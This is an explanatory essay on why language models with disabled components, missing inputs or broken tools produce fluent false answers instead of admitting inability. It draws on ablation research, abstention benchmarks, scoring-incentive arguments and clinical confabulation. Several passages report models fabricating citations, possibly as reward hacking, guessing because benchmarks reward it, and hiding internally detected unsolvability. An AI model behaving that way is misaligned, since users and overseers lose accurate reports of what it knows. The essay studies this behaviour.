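# Why language models with a disabled ability make up answers instead of saying they cannot answer

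## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies train these models to answer questions, summarise documents and operate other software. Each of these abilities depends on particular parts of the model, or on files and tools outside it. When one of these fails, the model often keeps producing fluent text without mentioning the failure.

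For example, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage about fictional cliffs known for their crimson colour at sunset. They switched off 100 of the parts that copy information out of a passage and asked what the cliffs were famous for. The model replied that people use the red flowers growing there in healing potions, with no sign that it had failed to retrieve the answer.

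The question is why a model with a disabled ability produces an answer when a short statement that something is missing would be true and more useful, and when the model does produce such a statement. Readers can see a fault only through the text that the model's ordinary process produces, so this process is explained first.

### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process roughly as follows. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the initial internal state at that token's position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the states. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information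 from earlier positions, and one feed-forward block (also called an MLP block), which processes the state at each position separately. A "component" means one attention head or one MLP block.

Components do not overwrite the internal state. They add to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final state is a sum: the starting numbers, plus everything the heads added, plus everything the MLP blocks added. A last step converts this sum into one score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

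probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Softmax produces probabilities that always add up to one, so some token always comes next, and no output is reserved for reporting a fault. A model can report a missing ability only by generating tokens that say so, and those tokens have to be chosen over the alternatives. Ferrando and colleagues note that the logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. So there is no level below which the logits count as too weak to support an answer.

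An invented case with made-up numbers shows what follows. A user pastes in a contract which says that the courts of Lisbon will hear any dispute, and asks which city's courts will hear disputes. Suppose only three tokens are in the running to start the reply: "Lisbon" with a logit of 6, "London" with 3, and "I" (the beginning of "I can't find it") with 1. Softmax gives Lisbon about 95%. Now remove one attention head that had copied the city from the contract and added 5 to Lisbon's score. Lisbon drops to 1, and London, whose own score has not moved, rises from about 5% to about 79%. The loss of the evidence has not made the model hesitant. It has made the runner-up the favourite. (In a real model later components also react to the missing contribution, which this sum ignores.)

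The scores come from training, which usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each component does, so that the model gives high probability to real text from a very large collection. They then train it to act as an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its replies. "I don't know" and "I can't open that file" get their scores from the same training as every other phrase.

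### Ablation and steering

Ablation means switching off or replacing the output of a chosen part of a model while it runs, to see what that part does. The weights don't change, so researchers can undo the ablation at once.

Researchers who disable part of a model have to replace that part's output with something else. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the part's average output over a set of other prompts, and resample ablation inserts its output on one particular other prompt. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the part being replaced. Ferrando and colleagues add that zeros and random noise can push a model out of its natural range of activity. A strange reply after zero ablation may therefore be caused by the zeros themselves and not by the loss of an ability.

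Resample ablation has a different problem, in that it gives the model new information. If researchers replace the head's output on the Lisbon contract with its output on a contract that names London, and the model then answers "London", it has used the inserted information rather than filled a gap. Such experiments are good for finding where a model does something, but they are weak evidence about what it does when it lacks the information it needs.

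Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a chosen direction in its internal activity, while leaving all its parts running. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on factual questions it had answered wrongly. Pushing the internal state along a suitable direction just before the first token turned most of the wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these openings became actual refusals. Pushing the opposite way turned refusals mostly into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. So the direction seems to control whether the model starts to answer, not what it has stored.

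### Five things that can happen

Suppose again that the user has pasted in the contract, and that the model has lost the ability to retrieve the city from it. Its reply could take one of five forms, each with an invented example:

- Correct answer by another route: "The courts of Lisbon."
- Confabulated answer: "The courts of London will hear any dispute."
- Off-task output: "A good contract protects both sides and sets clear delivery dates."
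- Visible breakdown: "courts courts }} the of of 7 the"
- Abstention or admission of inability: "I can't retrieve that part of the contract, so I can't tell you the city."

The reply "The contract does not name a city" counts as a confabulated answer because it is a false statement about the contract, even though it looks like abstention.

The correct answer survives more often than one might expect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This "self-repair" could suggest that the model registers the damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a more mundane explanation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons (single units inside an MLP block) that carried slightly more than half of the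 total effect on the verdict. They then turned the signal of these core neurons down in steps and measured how much other units, further along in the model, contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 units they tested, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × strength of the core signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. In 52 of the 68 units, γ was negative. These units oppose the core neurons even in the undamaged model, and when the core signal weakens, so does their opposition. This can happen without any part of the model detecting a fault, although it looks like a repair from outside. The evidence comes from one narrow task, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activity. Still, it means that compensation alone does not show that the model registered that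 something was wrong.

Visible breakdown seems to require a particular kind of damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins the model's ability to predict text. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing seven was enough, and the model then answered "What is the capital of France?" and four other simple questions with only rows of slashes. The collapse came suddenly. In a related model of the same size, "Paris" was still the top answer after the removal of one critical neuron (74% probability) and of two (46%), but removing a third cut its probability to 0.0005%, and some 30,000 tokens ranked above it. These neurons support language production as a whole, whereas the heads that Wu and colleagues switched off mostly affect whether the content is right. Damage that leaves the text fluent is more dangerous because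 it gives the reader no warning.

Undamaged models give a similar range of replies when users ask for things the models cannot do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) sorts such replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, into five types: refusing, answering with qualifications, redirecting the user to a different task, fabricating compliance, and attempting the task without mentioning any limits. It also notes that a transcript usually doesn't reveal whether the user's idea of the model changed. A user who stops writing may have gotten what they wanted or given up.

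### "I do not know this" and "I cannot do this at the moment"

The fifth outcome covers two kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. Abstention means declining to answer a question because its answer is not known or cannot be known, as in "I don't know who won that election." An admission of inability means reporting a problem with the system itself, which lacks an ability, tool or input that the task needs, as in "my search tool isn't responding."

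The difference matters in practice because a user who reads "I don't know" after a search tool has failed will probably conclude that the fact is obscure, and will not think to repair the tool.

Most experiments measure only abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, sorts studies by whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether answering fits human values. A disabled ability fits none of these categories well, although confidence comes closest. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark, counts a reply as abstention if it expresses a lack of knowledge or high uncertainty, or points out a problem in the question.

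Good results on such tests may not carry over to a damaged model, because a model can abstain based on the question's wording alone. In Kazei's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after the end of its training data. Nearly every question of that type named a year. The model refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that a cue in the question, rather than uncertainty about the answer, triggered the refusals. Questions put to a model with a disabled component are ordinary and contain no such cue.

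Some tests of models that use tools do separate the two statements. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) has one score for recognising that a request lacks information and another for recognising that a tool is missing or broken. The tool score is the share of replies that are "no" or "I don't know" when researchers ask the model whether it has the right tools for the task. A model that always replied "no" would get full marks on cases where the tool really is missing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instead instructs the model to check before it starts whether the task is feasible with the available tools, and to reply STOP if it is not. Both designs prompt the model to consider whether a tool is missing. Whether it would mention a missing tool unprompted is a harder question, and closer to the situation of the user with the contract.

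### Why "confabulation"

The popular word for a fluent false answer is "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences that could go wrong in this way. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces with no intention to deceive, though they concede it is less familiar and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate towards people with mental illness and signals more clearly that there is no malicious intent. NIST, the US standards agency, also lists the risk as "confabulation" in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024).

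Not everyone shares this preference. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That word suggests a deliberate act, which is a good reason to avoid it here. "Confabulation" is a psychiatric metaphor too. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) favour it in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but they say that patients and models are alike in their observable behaviour, not in the mechanism behind it.

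Researchers also disagree about what "confabulation" covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues instead use the word for errors that persist however one rephrases the question or changes the sampling settings. If some variation brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", so they would not count the cancer-drug example as confabulation.

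Neither test suits a disabled ability very well, because a damaged model might repeat one wrong answer or produce a new one each time. The broader, clinical definition of confabulation fits better. It covers false statements produced fluently and without intent to deceive when knowledge, memory or input is missing. In an ablation experiment, researchers can check directly whether something is missing by giving the same prompt to the same model with the disabled part switched back on.

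### How an ability goes missing

An ability can disappear in at least five ways:

- Ablation: researchers switch off or replace the output of some part while the model runs.
- Retraining: further training changes the weights so that the model no longer does something it used to do.
- Compression: engineers delete weights or store them less precisely, to make the model smaller or cheaper to run.
- Missing input: an image, file or passage never reaches the model.
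- Broken tool: a search engine, calculator or other outside program fails or returns a wrong result.

Ablation, retraining and compression damage the model itself, so the prompt is still complete and contains no sign of the fault. Any sign would be in the model's internal activity, and the model would need a process to detect it and report it in words. The damage may have impaired that process too, or training may never have produced one.

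When an input is missing, the model is intact and the evidence is in the prompt. For example, the user mentions an attached photograph, but there is no photograph. The model only needs to compare the request with what arrived, which is much closer to ordinary reading comprehension than to self-examination. A broken tool can resemble either a missing input or a disabled ability. If the tool returns an error message, the model can read the message and report the fault. If it returns a plausible wrong number, the prompt looks complete, and the model has no more evidence of a fault than it would if its own ability were disabled.

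## Theory: why training gives a damaged model little reason to say so

Whether a damaged model mentions the damage depends on how the damage changes the scores of its possible replies.

Suppose a user asks which sport a famous basketball player plays, and only four tokens could start the reply. One of them, "Sorry", would begin an apology. Then a component that supported the right answer fails, and the logit of "basketball" drops from 8 to 1. The numbers are invented, as in the contract example.

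| First token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 8 | 98.8% | 1 | 7.2% |
| Baseball | 3 | 0.7% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Tennis | 2.5 | 0.4% | 2.5 | 32.3% |
| Sorry | 1 | 0.09% | 1 | 7.2% |

The damage makes the apology 80 times as likely, but "baseball" is still e^(3−1), or about 7.4, times as likely as "Sorry", just as it was before. The ratio stays the same because softmax divides the probability that "basketball" lost among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. If the software always picks the top token, the apology never appears. "Sorry" would need more than 2 added to its logit to become the top token, and the loss of support for "basketball" doesn't raise that logit.

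*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this comparison by taking the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention. In ten open models, the sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. In the basketball example, the damage shrinks the margin from 7 to 2, which is still positive, so the model answers.

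### Why the apology starts so far behind

Under the standard pretraining objective, each example pushes down the logit of every wrong token with a gradient equal to that token's current probability. For the intact model above, that is 0.007 for "baseball" and 0.0009 for "Sorry". So once a model gives the right answer nearly all the probability, further examples of the same question hardly affect which token comes second. The ranking of the wrong tokens decides the reply after the damage, and it comes mostly from other text, where names of sports follow questions about an athlete's sport far more often than apologies do.

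Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a more general result. They show that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even when the training text contains no errors and plenty of "I don't know". Their proof uses the fact that any language model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones: it counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and derive

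rate of false output ≥ 2 × the classifier's error rate − (number of valid responses ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, which comes up again below. Take a birthday that the training text never mentions. There are 364 false dates and only two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. The classifier can't tell the true date from the others, so its error rate is high. If δ is small, the model has to produce false dates. In a simplified setting, the rate of false output is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of all birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

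A model that has lost access to a fact is in a similar position to one that never learned it, except that the question still looks like one it can answer.

### The scoring argument

Later training could make the model more likely to say that it cannot answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

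Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points, with "I don't know" still at 0. Answering pays when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L > 0, that is, when p > L ÷ (1 + L)

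Testers who want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t can set the penalty L to t ÷ (1 − t), because L ÷ (1 + L) then equals t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and should answer. At 70% it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. The damaged model above gives "baseball" a probability of 53%. If that is its chance of being right, ordinary scoring and a penalty of 1 both favour guessing, while a penalty of 3 favours abstaining.

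Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rank such a response below a fair answer that contains factual errors. This can greatly affect rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if one point were deducted for each error, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

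Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to reject the more cautious one. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut errors in all four frontier models they tried but also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro.

All of this concerns intact models, so extending it to damaged ones requires an inference. Nobody scores the model when a component fails, so its tendencies at that point come from earlier training. If that training favoured guessing on every hard question, the model will probably also guess when a fault makes an easy question hard.

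It is less certain how much of the guessing comes from reward. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve open models, saved at different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training (everything after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before running the study, that the rise would be steepest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", since models that had merely learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. An experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the matter, but this study didn't change it.

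### Objections and replies

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that a transformer must always continue the text and has no internal representation of its own knowledge. Even "I don't know" is only a pattern it reproduces when the context calls for it. On their account, changing the rewards would alter how often models guess but would not remove the cause. Only an outside program that checks each claim against a trusted database could do that.

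In the 2025 version of the scoring paper, Kalai and colleagues had already answered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for the public, states more simply that models can abstain when uncertain. This reply shows that a system can avoid false answers by abstaining, but not that a transformer trained on ordinary text will learn when to abstain.

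Still, models do carry usable information about their own uncertainty, at least when intact, and Ackermann and Emanuilov go too far in denying it. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of questions, and in all 30 combinations the margin between answering and abstaining tended to be higher for answerable questions. In a pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, confidence closely tracked the error rate (a correlation of −0.97). Whether this information controls the reply is a separate question.

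A more practical objection is that models often respond poorly to the remedy Kalai and colleagues suggest, which is to state the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. The four frontier models they tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties of up to 100 points and found that they almost never abstained. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found much the same, even with an explicit instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to answer.

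*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the stakes from the effect of the wording in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion weights). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

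*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides some evidence on the other side. Gemma 3 27B abstained more when its confidence was low, but without a stated threshold, it became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. With a stated threshold, its confidence affected its decision only about two thirds as much as it should have.

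These results don't refute the scoring argument, because they come from models that developers trained mostly under the old rules, and a sentence in the prompt can't be expected to undo that training. But if abstention in models like Moon's depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the chance of being right, a silent fault is unlikely to trigger it, because the fault lowers that chance without changing the wording.

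### Calibration before and after damage

A model is calibrated when its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. If it gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 70 should be correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong very often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

Pretraining tends to produce calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements a model rates above some level by a factor s, then rescale so that everything adds up to one. If the model were overconfident about those statements, an s slightly below 1 would improve its predictions. Training keeps making small changes that improve predictions, so it should already have removed any error that such a simple change could fix. The δ in the formula above is the rate at which the training loss would change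 as s moves away from 1, so it should be near zero at the end of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred outputs.

The argument applies to the intact model that training produced. Ablating a component creates a different model, whose calibration training has not optimised. In the basketball example, the damaged model gives "baseball" a probability of 53%. That figure would be calibrated if the leading answer were right in about 53% of similar cases, but nothing in the arithmetic ensures this. The 53% comes from how the model ranked the runners-up, which training hardly affected while the right answer dominated.

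Models are seldom trained while damaged. Some developers switch off random units during training, a technique called dropout, but the text the model has to predict stays the same. Dropout therefore rewards a model for compensating for missing parts and never for reporting them. Training a model to abstain has a similar gap, because it usually pairs "I don't know" with questions the intact model can't answer, such as those about obscure people or future events. Training pairs a question about a famous basketball player with an answer.

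This argument rests on how training works, not on measurements of damaged models. The closest support is a survey, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which describes overconfidence as particularly severe on rare questions and on questions unlike the training data. A damaged internal state is also unlike anything in training, so one might expect overconfidence there too. But damage could also flatten the probabilities and make a model look less sure, as it did in the example, where the leading token fell from 99% to 53%. Only someone who reads the probabilities could notice that drop, because the text shows just the word "baseball".

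### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, published in 2025 by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, is the broadest test of how well intact models abstain. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, in six groups: questions with no known answer, false premises, answers that may have gone out of date, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Some of the missing-context questions are ordinary maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A smaller language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

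Across the 20 models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain better either.

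Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Two such models, built on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts, and generally abstained even less when allowed to reason for longer. They often invented the missing context, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but didn't indicate this in their output.

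This fits the scoring argument, since reasoning training usually rewards only a correct final answer. *AbstentionBench* offers a fairly direct comparison, because Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered abstention.

The models in that test are now old, and newer results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three question sets that also appear in AbstentionBench. The models still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions overall, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. But reasoning training evidently doesn't have to stop a model from abstaining. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions that Kalai and colleagues gave it, while the older o4-mini declined under 3%.

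### Three places where damage can fall

So far the example has assumed that damage removes only the support for the right answer. A fault could also change the logit of the apology, and then the outcome may be quite different. It helps to separate three things that a model needs in order to answer when it can and abstain when it can't:

- the content of the answer, here the link between the player and basketball
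- the known-answer signal, internal activity that marks the player's name as one the model can deal with, whether or not the fact is available
- the abstention pathway, the components that raise the logit of "Sorry" or "I don't know"

Suppose abstention is the default. The pathway gives "Sorry" a logit of 9 on every question, and the known-answer signal subtracts 8 from it when the name is familiar. That leaves the 1 in the original example. With the other logits as before, the invented numbers give:

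| What is damaged | Name in the question | Right answer | Wrong answers | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Familiar | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Content | Familiar | 7.2% | 85.6% | 7.2% |
| Known-answer signal | Familiar | 26.8% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Content and signal | Familiar | <0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Abstention pathway | Familiar | 98.9% | 1.1% | <0.1% |
| Abstention pathway | Unfamiliar | 7.6% | 89.7% | 2.8% |

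(In the last row the right answer has a logit of 1, because the model never learned it, and "Sorry" has a logit of 0.)

Losing the content alone should produce confabulation, because the surviving signal still suppresses abstention. Losing only the signal should make the model decline questions even though the right answers are as strongly supported as before. Losing the abstention pathway should produce confabulation on unfamiliar questions but not on familiar ones, so a test with only easy questions would miss the damage.

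The row for combined damage is less intuitive because it implies that wider damage can make a model more honest than narrow damage. If the scheme is right, a model that loses both the fact and the signal correctly abstains, while a model that loses only the fact makes up an answer.

The predictions about the known-answer signal assume that the model abstains by default. Nguyen and colleagues describe what seems closer to the reverse, with support for answering building up in earlier layers and later components often failing to overturn it. If a model answers by default and abstains only when something marks a name as unfamiliar, losing the known-answer signal might have little effect, while losing the unfamiliarity marker would cause the model to confabulate.

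Researchers can test these predictions with ablation and steering, which let them choose which part to disturb. If a model regularly abstained after losing only the content, with the known-answer signal shown to be intact, that would count against the scheme, because it would suggest that some process in the model checks whether retrieval worked. The scheme also predicts that even in the good outcomes, the model will abstain rather than report an inability. A model in the fourth row would reply that it doesn't know which sport the player plays, and a user would have no way to tell that it could have answered before the damage.

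## Clinical studies of patients who do not notice a deficit

Some people who lose an ability through brain damage do not report the loss. They may insist that a paralysed arm works, describe a room they cannot see, or recount events that never happened. Other patients with the same deficits know they have them. Comparing the two groups helps show what else must go wrong for a deficit to go unnoticed.

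### Paralysis, blindness and memory

In *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914), the neurologist Joseph Babinski described two women who seemed unaware that their left side was paralysed. When he asked one of them to move her left arm, she either did not respond or said that it was done. Babinski called the condition anosognosia, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease", and the term now covers unawareness of any deficit caused by brain damage. Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* quotes him as writing that such patients "do not know or seem not to know" that they are paralysed, which leaves open whether some part of them does know.

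Anton's syndrome is unawareness of blindness. The blindness is cortical, meaning that it comes from damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, describe JC, a 39-year-old man who lost his sight after a brain haemorrhage and could not tell light from dark. At home he tripped over the furniture and told his wife that she had left a mess. He kept asking for the keys to his truck because, he said, it was badly parked. JC also believed that he was dead. Medication relieved that belief, but he went on behaving and speaking as if he could see. (He is not a pure case, since he also had severe bleeding inside both eyes.)

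In amnesia, the false statements concern the patient's own life. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, in a 1995 chapter also titled *Confabulation*, printed an interview with a 61-year-old man, whom later writers call Henry, who had extensive damage to both frontal lobes. Henry correctly said that he was married and had four children, and he gave the ages of two sons almost correctly. But he said he had been married for about four months, when it was over thirty years. Asked how he had four grown children after four months, he laughed and replied that they were adopted. He agreed that this sounded a little strange, but rejected the true figure when Moscovitch offered it. When questioned further, he said that he had been married before and divorced, and because he was Catholic, he also gave a reason why the first marriage had not counted.

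Moscovitch calls Henry's answer of four months a primary confabulation and most of the rest secondary confabulations. Henry gave the first as an honest answer to a simple question, and told the adoption story only when that answer conflicted with something else he knew. A secondary confabulation looks like an attempt to hide a problem, so without this distinction it is easy to assume that the primary one had the same purpose.

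Henry made his false statements in response to questions, but other patients confabulate spontaneously and act on what they say. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, studied 29 patients with amnesia, including ten who confabulated in this way. One woman repeatedly prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. One man believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who regularly visited him in hospital.

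### The split-brain experiments

People can confabulate even when the part of the brain that speaks is undamaged. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this surgery, the halves can no longer share most of what they see, and in most people only the left half can talk.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage split-brain patient known as P.S. He looked at the centre of a screen while two pictures flashed up, too briefly for him to move his eyes. Only the left half of his brain received the picture on the right, a chicken's claw, and only the right half received the picture on the left, a snow scene. P.S. then pointed to matching pictures on the table. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel to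 match the snow. When the researchers asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had not received the snow scene. It had only the claw and the sight of his left hand pointing at a shovel, and P.S. gave an explanation that fitted both. Gazzaniga called the process behind such explanations the "interpreter". Few people have had this operation, and the term describes what they do more than it explains how they do it. Still, the experiment shows that a person can lack information without noticing that it is missing.

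Healthy people do something similar. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) discusses a study in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour, never the position. Bortolotti points out that they could not really have said "I don't know", because they had no indication that the true cause was hidden from them.

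### How often patients fail to notice

The usual figure for unawareness of one-sided weakness after a stroke is 10% to 18%. It appears in a medical reference article, StatPearls' *Anosognosia* (2023), and in a recent review, Hulbig's *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026). StatPearls takes the figure from work by Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath. In an earlier conference abstract, *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited* (2004), they noted that previous estimates ranged from 17% to 58% and suggested that differing criteria might explain the spread.

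Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), show how much the criterion and the timing of the test affect whether a patient counts as unaware. They followed patients with left-sided weakness after a right-hemisphere stroke and scored their awareness of the weakness. Patients scored 0 if they mentioned it in answer to a general question, 1 if they mentioned it only when asked about the limb, 2 if they admitted it only after failing to move as requested, and 3 if they never admitted it.

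| Time since stroke | Patients tested | Score of 1 or more | Score of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 50% | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 43% | 18% |
| About 6 months | 19 | 11% | 5% |

Counting everyone who didn't mention the weakness unprompted gives 50% at three days, while the stricter criterion gives 32%. The 5% at six months represents a single patient, and only 14 people took part in all three rounds, so the size of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. The figures also leave out left-hemisphere strokes, which often impair language and make awareness hard to test. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a systematic review, found only small studies with very different methods.

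Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often people with cortical blindness fail to notice that they are blind, a condition called Anton's syndrome. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues count fewer than 30 published cases since 1965 and state that most people with cortical blindness do not develop the syndrome.

### Losing the ability is not enough

These figures suggest that paralysis does not by itself cause unawareness of it. If it did, nearly all paralysed patients would be unaware of their paralysis, at least at first, but half of the patients whom Vocat and colleagues tested at three days mentioned their weakness without prompting. The earlier studies they review found no reliable link between the severity of the weakness and unawareness of it.

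Memory is a harder test, because a person who forgets every failure might be expected not to know that their memory is poor. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti et al., 2020) describes two patients with Alzheimer's disease, one at an early stage, who completed a questionnaire about their difficulties. A relative or carer answered the same questions, and a large gap between the scores indicates unawareness. A.R., a 77-year-old woman, scored her difficulties at 7 or 8, while her carer scored them at 20. A.G., a man in his late fifties, scored his at 5, and his carer scored them at 7. A.G. did considerably worse than A.R. on most of the memory tests, but he knew that his memory was poor.

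A.G. also confabulated; for instance, he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. So a patient can admit that an ability is impaired and still trust what it produces. A language model would behave similarly if it warned the user that its memory is unreliable and then stated a false memory as fact. Two patients can't establish a general rule, and A.G.'s claims came close to delusions, but these cases show that awareness of a deficit and confabulation can vary independently.

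Patients can also be unaware of one deficit but aware of another. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to judge how well they had done at listing words, and errors in these judgments were unrelated to unawareness of paralysis. Unawareness of paralysis was also unrelated to unawareness of neglect, a loss of attention to one side of space. These results are hard to explain by the breakdown of a single general monitor, a process that checks whether other processes work.

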